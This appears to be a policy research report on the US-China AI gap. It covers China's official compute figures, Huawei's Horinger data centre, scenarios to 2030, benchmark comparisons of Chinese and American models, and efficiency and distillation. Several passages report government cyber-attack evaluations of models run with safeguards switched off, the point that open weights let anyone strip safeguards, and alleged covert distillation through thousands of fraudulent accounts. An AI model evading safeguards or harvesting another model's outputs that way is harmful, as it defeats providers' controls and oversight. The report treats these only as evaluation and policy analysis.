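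The official figure supports Zakaria's count of chips inside China fairly well. It falls between his total without rentals, 1.8 million H100e, and his total without rentals or smuggled chips, 1.36 million. This is a better check than Corvino's because the government presumably counts installed equipment rather than chip sales, and so would make different mistakes.

| Date | Official capacity (exaFLOPS, 16-bit) | H100e |
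|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

The June 2026 figure comes from Xinhua (2026), which also reported growth of 177% in a year. That growth rate is consistent with the June 2025 figure of 788 exaFLOPS, so the series appears to use one unit throughout. The increase of 0.6 million H100e in the first half of 2026 is plausible, because China was on course to make about 1.1 million that year and was still importing some. The increase of 0.8 million in the second half of 2025 looks high, because Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and of smuggling for all of 2025 total about 1.1 million at most. Part of that increase may reflect more complete reporting.

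Older official figures used a different unit, which has misled people. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) presents a rise from 90 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 788 six months later as a "significant increase". But Gu reported that the market research firm IDC had put the 2024 capacity at 725 exaFLOPS, eight times the official figure.

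Another document makes the change of unit almost certain. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), from a research academy under China's industry ministry, gives the 788 exaFLOPS for AI at 16-bit precision. It also puts all computing in eight national hubs at 215.5 exaFLOPS a few months earlier. Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025) says those hubs hold about 80% of China's AI capacity, which would be about 630 exaFLOPS. The hubs' AI computing can't be three times as large as all their computing, so the smaller figure was most likely measured at a higher precision, at which chips run more slowly.

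China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* (2026) compares China's official figure of 1,882 exaFLOPS for March 2026 with the roughly 300 exaFLOPS of the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and infers that Western estimates miss much of China's compute. However, the Top500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do many times more slowly than the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI, and most companies don't enter their AI clusters. Converted to H100e, the official figure is close to what Western analysts get by counting chips, so it isn't evidence of a hidden stock.

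### The claim that China holds 39% of world capacity

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a CAICT white paper that gives China 39% of the world's intelligent computing capacity and the United States 31%, and takes this as a sign that China has an advantage in total volume. Other estimates put the United States well ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China.

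The 39% share can't describe the end of 2025. If 1,590 exaFLOPS were 39% of the world's capacity, the world would have had only 4.1 million H100e. But by October 2025 Nvidia had disclosed shipments of about 11.5 million H100e outside China, which would leave China with at most about 12%. Qian and Liu don't say which year the shares are for, so the figures may describe an earlier year, when American companies had built much less.

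The official figures make such claims easy to produce for two reasons. First, Chinese authorities count AI capacity nationwide, but no American agency publishes an equivalent total, so anyone comparing the two has to estimate the American side and can easily miss chips in private data centres. Second, comparing a Chinese figure at 16-bit precision with a foreign one in the older unit would make China's compute look about eight times larger than it is, so a country with nine times China's actual compute would appear roughly level with it. It is unknown whether CAICT did this. The National Data Administration itself ranks China second in the world.

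### The target for 2030

*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), a secondary source, reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan in September 2026 that aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030. The article doesn't state the numerical precision, but it is probably 16-bit, because the ministry's own figure for March 2026, reported in *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026), matches the 16-bit figure that CGTN (2026) reported for that date. The target would then equal about 9.9 million H100e, or half that if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

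At 16 bits, capacity would have to grow about 40% a year from June 2026, far slower than the 177% of the year before. Limited domestic supply could still make this hard, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 million H100e with Chinese memory in 2028. The target would be easy to reach only in Epoch AI's rougher scenario for 2030. 9.9 million H100e is less than half of what Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

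Hart also reports planned investment of $532 billion in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. This figure is not specific to AI chips.

### Why concentration matters for training

The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so a large national total helps with training only if enough of the chips are in one place. Inference is much easier to spread across locations.

China's stock consists of many weak chips. ChinaTalk's counts imply about 4.8 million chips inside the country, averaging 0.38 H100-equivalents each. According to the National Data Administration, China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips by the end of 2025. If all 42 were close to that minimum size, they would hold only about 9% of the chips in the country.

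How useful a cluster of 10,000 chips is for frontier training depends heavily on the type of chip. Running at a third of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a pre-training run of Kimi K3's estimated size in about 78 days. The same number of Ascend 910Bs would need about seven months, and H20s about 17 months, even if they were equally efficient.

The government is trying to connect scattered data centres into a national computing network. Gao reported that at the end of 2025 the government's platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOPS but send work to only 96,000. Those 96,000 petaFLOPS are 6% of the national total, or about 97,000 H100e. By March 2026 the platform had connected 1.37 million petaFLOPS, according to CGTN. Such a network can find idle chips for inference or small experiments, but it can't combine them into one training cluster.

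American compute is also divided among rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, Parrack estimates that this 3.5-fold advantage might make research only about 1.9 times as fast. One objection is that Beijing could pool its companies' chips in one project while Washington could not. Pooling would narrow the gap between single developers without increasing China's total compute, although the chips would still have to be in the right places.

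A few Chinese projects are large enough for frontier-scale training. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new site in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would amount to about 82,000 H100e, or half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If they trained as efficiently as Cunningham estimates for a smaller cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A reported plan can't prove that China has moved from planning to execution, although Hart considers it proof.

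### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

The best public estimate of a large Chinese AI site comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images to examine the cooling equipment. AI servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much computing equipment a building can support.

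The northern zone has few cooling towers and probably houses ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye looked for signs that each was running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which show that the blades were moving. Three appeared to be in use, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

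To estimate the number of chips inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation:

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 ≈ 82,500 H100e

The published estimate is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If the four buildings have equal capacity, the three in use have about 215 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible for a server's share of power. The riskiest assumption is the type of chip, because Nvidia B200s drawing similar power would give the site about three times as much compute, well above the interval. But Huawei would be unlikely to fill its flagship site with a competitor's chips, and the company's documents describe its own servers there.

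Horinger would then hold about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye put those sales at 907,000, compared with Zakaria's 650,000. The extra chips would add about 200,000 H100e to the national total.

Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, though the estimate ranges from about 3% to 12%. Colossus 2 alone would have more than 1.1 million H100e, about half of China's official capacity in June 2026. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. They searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by the data-centre company VNET in Inner Mongolia and the other by Huawei in Wuhu. Their search could have missed a site, but a Chinese rival to Colossus 2 would need a lot of cooling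 equipment, which would make it easier to spot.

Horinger is still large by the standards of a single training run. All of its operating chips together could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months at 16% of peak speed, which is about what Meituan's cluster may have averaged when it trained LongCat 2.0. This assumes that fast links connect buildings in two zones and that the campus has no other customers, but Cottier and Bye think it serves many users.

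### How the gap could change by 2030

In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group published scenarios for the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud providers, and the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and then falls. In the strict enforcement scenario, the US blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 chips, which doubles the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12.

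| US-China compute ratio in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth in Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

The two scenarios differ in 2027 mainly because of access to foreign chips, since Chinese factories can't expand fast enough by then to replace the chips that strict enforcement would cut off. By 2030, domestic output matters a great deal in both scenarios. Rhodium calls it the dominant variable under strict enforcement, when Chinese firms would have few other sources of chips.

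Rhodium's numbers for 2030 put China's compute at 20% or 33% of America's under the transactional policy and 6% or 20% under strict enforcement, with the higher figure in each pair assuming strong domestic growth. Strong domestic growth therefore adds about 14 percentage points under either policy, and access to foreign chips adds about the same. Domestic output looks much more important under strict enforcement when the figures are compared as ratios, but this is partly because the 6% starting point is so small.

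Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei support the weak case for most of the period, although a late surge in memory production could change that. Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two policies most likely.

The scenarios treat US policy and Chinese chip production as independent, which opponents of controls dispute. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant faster. If he is right, strict enforcement would tend to bring strong domestic growth and a transactional policy would tend to bring weak growth, so the ratio in 2030 would be 5 either way. If Chinese output instead depends mainly on how quickly its memory makers and chip factories can expand, enforcement could determine whether the ratio is 5 or 17.

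## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available American models on a broad index. In cyberattack skills, the gap was probably four to seven months. Other measurements from the same year range from six weeks to eight months. According to one forecast in July, Chinese developers would need eleven months to match the strongest American model. Much of this spread comes from differences in how analysts calculate the gap.

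### Turning scores into months

The capability gap is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same measured ability. Most analysts look backward. They score many models on one index, take the follower's score, and find the date when the leading side first reached it. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score, so it requires a forecast. If both sides improve along straight lines:

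backward gap = difference in score ÷ leader's gain per month

forward gap = difference in score ÷ follower's gain per month

The forward gap is longer than the backward gap when the leader is improving faster, and shorter when the follower is. The follower is improving faster in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data from METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by how long people need for the tasks the systems can do. The task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. Mozilla reports a lag of 4.4 months, which it equates with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. This is a backward gap, because closed models need 4.4 months to improve by that factor. Open models need only 3.1 months, so the forward gap is more than a month shorter.

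Chinese and American models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts either use the American models that score just above and below the Chinese one or fit trend lines to both countries' scores. Trend lines smooth out the jumps between releases, but they can hide a real change in the pace of progress.

The choice of dates can matter even more. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher, at 146.8. Epoch AI gives o3 a publication date of December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date of April 2025. K2 Thinking was 10.5 months behind o3 by the publication date and 6.7 months behind by the release date.

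A gap also grows until the follower releases a new model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score had not changed.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index and sets their weights by hand. Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, instead use item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students, and a task that only the best models solve counts as hard.

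CAISI uses the simplest version:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's scale, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

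Epoch AI's index uses scores on whole benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the index also estimates a slope for each benchmark, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. Models don't all need to have scores on the same benchmarks, which helps when comparing models released years apart.

The method's main weakness is that it describes each model's ability with one number. Recent Chinese models have done much better at mathematics than at cyber tasks, so their overall score depends on how much of each the index contains.

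### Kimi K3, six weeks or eleven months behind

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated its gap in several ways.

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which came out 49 and 37 days before K3. That makes a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or about 1.5 months when interpolated by score.

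Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available benchmark results, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. K3 ranked between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were 5.3 and 4.4 months old, and its score was much closer to GPT-5.3-Codex's.

| Index | Nearest models, looking back | Fitted trends, looking back | Fitted trends, looking forward |
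|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months | – |
| Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months | 11 months (90% interval 8.7–14.4) |

For the forward estimate, scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score was 161. The overall Chinese trend would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the release. Moonshot's trend would reach it in 8.6 months and Z.ai's in 8.8.

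These forecasts also depend on the starting date. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from then would give more than 12 months instead of 11. Counting from the public release in June of Fable 5, which scored almost as high, gives less than nine months.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only the release dates of the two neighbouring models. K3's own 90% interval is 4.3 points wide, which equals more than three and a half months of progress at the roughly 14 points a year that OpenAI's models were gaining.

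The two indexes rate K3 differently mainly because they contain different tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was very good at both. The ECI score also drew on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own choice of 35 benchmarks was more flattering to K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, though it beat Fable 5 on only 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent skills, and none tested cyber skills or long documents.

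The ECI figure is the better guide to general ability. The Artificial Analysis figure is more indicative of everyday commercial usefulness, and scaling01 interprets that index the same way.

### Is the gap closing?

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. All the models that led the index in that period were American.

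Epoch AI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models give smaller numbers. *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months, from an October 2025 study. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) puts the average since January at four months, or 8 ECI points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, but OpenAI released them about eight months apart, so a gap in points doesn't convert into a fixed number of months.

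These figures measure how far behind open-weight models are, whether or not the models are Chinese. Some of the best used to be American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts only 71 days behind at its release in 2024. Such models shorten the open-weight gap but not the Chinese one. The figures also leave out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. For 2026, the open-weight gap is a reasonable substitute for the Chinese one, because the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese.

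Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the measure. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin fitted a line to the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. He doubted the result and repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average lag across those was just under five months and had barely changed over time.

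Raschka measured the gap on 3 December. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

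Raschka's figure for K3 also shows how much the choice of index matters. He puts K3 95 days behind at release, about twice the 1.5 months that scaling01 found on the same company's other index. Raschka counts from the day the weights became public, which Moonshot had planned for 27 July at the latest. If Moonshot kept to that plan, the later date accounts for at most 11 of the extra days.

No single set of benchmarks works well for the whole period, because old ones become too easy to separate the leading models and new ones are too hard for earlier models. SemiAnalysis therefore divides its comparison of open and closed models into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

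### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's estimate of the gap is at the high end. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
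| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
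| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Other estimates for the same model are much lower. DeepSeek itself said that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. The benchmark scores in its technical report looked even better, and CAISI calculated that they would put V4 only about two months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index the gap was 2.2 months, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

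The most serious objection to CAISI's result concerns its choice and weighting of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but was far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and two of those three benchmarks are the only ones in their domains. Applying those weights to the nine benchmark results alone makes the three weak results count for half of the total. CAISI replies that it committed to its tests in advance, so it can't have picked them because V4 did badly. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that abstract puzzles deserve as much weight as all of software engineering.

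Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in other programming languages. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on an existing hacking-practice platform, so private questions can't fully explain its low scores. CAISI estimated V4's score on that benchmark from a subset of the tasks, which makes it less certain than the others.

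Testers can also make a model look weak by running it badly. CAISI ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which rules out a basic error. That match is weaker evidence that V4 was run well on the programming and cyber tests, where models worked through CAISI's standard agent software with a limited number of tokens. Developers usually tune a model for particular agent software, and some models need more tokens than others to finish a task. CAISI used the same software and limits for every model, so the comparison is consistent but may not show each model at its best.

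CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. The commerce secretary presented its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, from September 2025, as evidence of American dominance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. This interest in the result is a reason to check CAISI's method, and CAISI published enough of it to check. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

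Eight months is probably about right for V4's ability on unfamiliar work, and too long for mathematics and science questions. The figure also understates how large the American lead was in April, because the backward gap barely reflects a jump the leader has just made. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, and 261 of those points separated it from Opus 4.6, released only about two months earlier.

### Cyber skills

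Governments have tested Chinese models most closely on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared models in July on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the main range. UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the range results less because there are few ranges. It also said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out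 of them.

A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 later that month appeared to show a much larger gap. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The benchmark has 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into a working attack, and the last stage is running any code the attacker likes. K3 never reached the last stage, while the top American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

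*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it six and seven times.

These results are solid evidence that K3 was well behind, but they support only a rough estimate of its overall cyber ability. UK AISI and CAISI based that estimate on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider interval than other models' estimates. The range runs had a limit of 100 million tokens, which may hurt a model that works at greater length. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare what the models can do, but the public could not have used the American models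 without them.

A large gap in scores can amount to only a few months when the leading models are improving quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced for Mythos Preview five months earlier (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI found a similar lag on its own index of cyber benchmarks, where GLM-5.3 scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

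UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, then found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a gap of four or five months. Neither model finished the hardest range. On another, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. UK AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July while both sides improved.

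### Why some gaps are larger than others

Some gaps look small because the test is too easy. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. Most of the models in that evaluation scored between 85% and 90% on the test, so it could hardly have revealed a large difference. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

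Developers can also raise their scores without cheating, by training models on many tasks similar to those in the public benchmarks their customers look at. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about 8–10 months behind on private ones and 4–6 months behind on public ones. American companies also train for public benchmarks, so this distorts the gap only if one side does it more. The private benchmarks may also happen to test harder skills. Still, the difference is similar in size to the disagreement over V4 Pro, and it suggests that public scores make Chinese models look a few months closer to American ones than they are.

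Hacking a network takes many steps, and a model that is nearly as good at each step can still fall well behind over the whole attack. UK AISI could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. The Decoder suggests another cause: Anthropic blocks advanced hacking answers, so rivals can't learn that skill by distilling Claude.

Unreleased American models make the measured gap smaller than the true one, as easy tests do. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got the comparable Fable 5, so counting from the public release would date that level of ability too late. But Chinese companies also finish models before releasing them, so an analyst should add only the difference between the two delays to the measured gap. Nobody outside the companies knows that difference,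 though scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month.

### Which number to use

| Question | Suitable measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| How current is the best Chinese model that a customer can use? | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| How long after a closed American model do attackers get similar hacking skills without safeguards? | UK AISI and Barry, late 2026 | 4–7 months |
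| How far behind is a Chinese model on a broad mix that includes unfamiliar tasks? | CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months |
| How far behind have Chinese models been over several years? | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| How long will Chinese developers need to match today's best American model? | scaling01, July 2026 | 9–11 months |

For the second question, the lag should run to the date the weights become public, because from then on anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. For the last question, the interval matters more than the central figure, because the forecast assumes that Chinese developers keep improving at their past rate. A customer with a specific job in mind would do better to test the models on it. For example, K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, even though it was months behind on the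 ECI.

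## How do Chinese developers stay close with less compute?

Chinese developers stay within months of American ones largely because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls quickly, so a follower can match an older American model with a fraction of the original compute. Efficient designs help them get more from scarce chips, but American developers can use the same designs. Distillation from American models also helps, and DeepSeek's researchers reportedly think the lag would grow by three to six months without it.

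The size of the compute deficit depends on which companies are compared. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But MiniMax and Z.ai are small next to Alibaba or ByteDance, and Parrack estimated a ratio of only 3.5 to one between a leading US developer and a leading Chinese one. Kimi K3's pre-training compute was within a factor of five of the ceiling Kaplan gave for most Claude models in 2026. Deficits of roughly 3.5 to 10 times have therefore coincided with a lag of three to eight months.

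### Cheaper designs

Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token. Its mixture-of-experts design saves much less compute than this figure suggests, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would need far fewer to perform as well.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also both use multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek invented. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This version keeps a compressed record of the earlier tokens, so the chip has less to store and fetch from memory. It mainly makes inference more efficient, including the large amount of inference in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made reinforcement learning more efficient still with GRPO, a training method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Older methods needed a second network to predict the score.

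Training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic could at best halve DeepSeek's chip-hours, because Nvidia's chips calculate up to twice as fast in 8-bit. It doesn't change the number of operations, so it can't explain how a Chinese model does well with fewer FLOP.

It is hard to estimate how much compute a company used from its own claims of efficiency. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. If so, GLM-5.4 is about three to four times smaller than the models it matches, but Z.ai could still have used a great deal of compute to train it.

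A shortage of compute may have pushed Chinese researchers towards such methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards compression, fine-tuning that uses less compute, and more efficient inference. ChatGPT came out that same autumn, so the controls may not have caused the shift. These techniques also reduce the compute needed to adapt and run models more than the compute needed to pre-train them.

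Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute invent better methods faster than rivals with more. Testing an idea takes compute, and some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. American companies can also pay researchers more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Because Chinese developers publish so much, their rivals can adopt whatever works.

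### The follower's advantage

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer that reaches a given ability seven months after the leader would then need less compute by a factor of:

6^(7/12) ≈ 2.8

That is about 35% of what the leader used. The factor is only 1.6 after three months.

Falling requirements alone would take about 15 months to offset a tenfold deficit. But the follower is matching an older American model, which may have come from a smaller training run than the current one. If both sides use the same methods, the lag works out as:

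lag in years = ln(compute deficit) ÷ ln(6 × yearly growth factor of the leader's runs)

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lag if the leader's runs stay the same size | Lag if they grow 4.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| 20 times | 20 months | 11 months |

The 4.8-fold growth rate is Epoch AI's older trend for developers outside China. At that rate, compute deficits of 3.5 to 10 times produce lags of four to eight months, which are close to the measured lags, so distillation would explain little. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic's runs have grown much more slowly. If so, the formula predicts a longer lag than analysts have measured, and Chinese developers must have some other help.

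Another assumption behind the table is that followers learn each improvement at once. Some methods do spread quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team built its own version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The team's version scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for the original, and used about half the compute. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took about ten times as much training compute as R1, although the o1 figure is speculative.

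Copying still takes time, since a developer that learns a new method may need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from others. Epoch AI concludes that copying alone can't make up for a tenfold compute deficit.

### What American companies allege

Distillation in the strict sense trains a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. American companies don't show customers those probabilities, so Chinese developers have to work with finished answers. They send an American model many tasks, keep the good responses and train their own model to imitate them. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a published case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used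 about 5,000 answers from o1 to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

The dispute is mainly about secret collection of model outputs on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

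Anthropic's September figures were higher again. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them for different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
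| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

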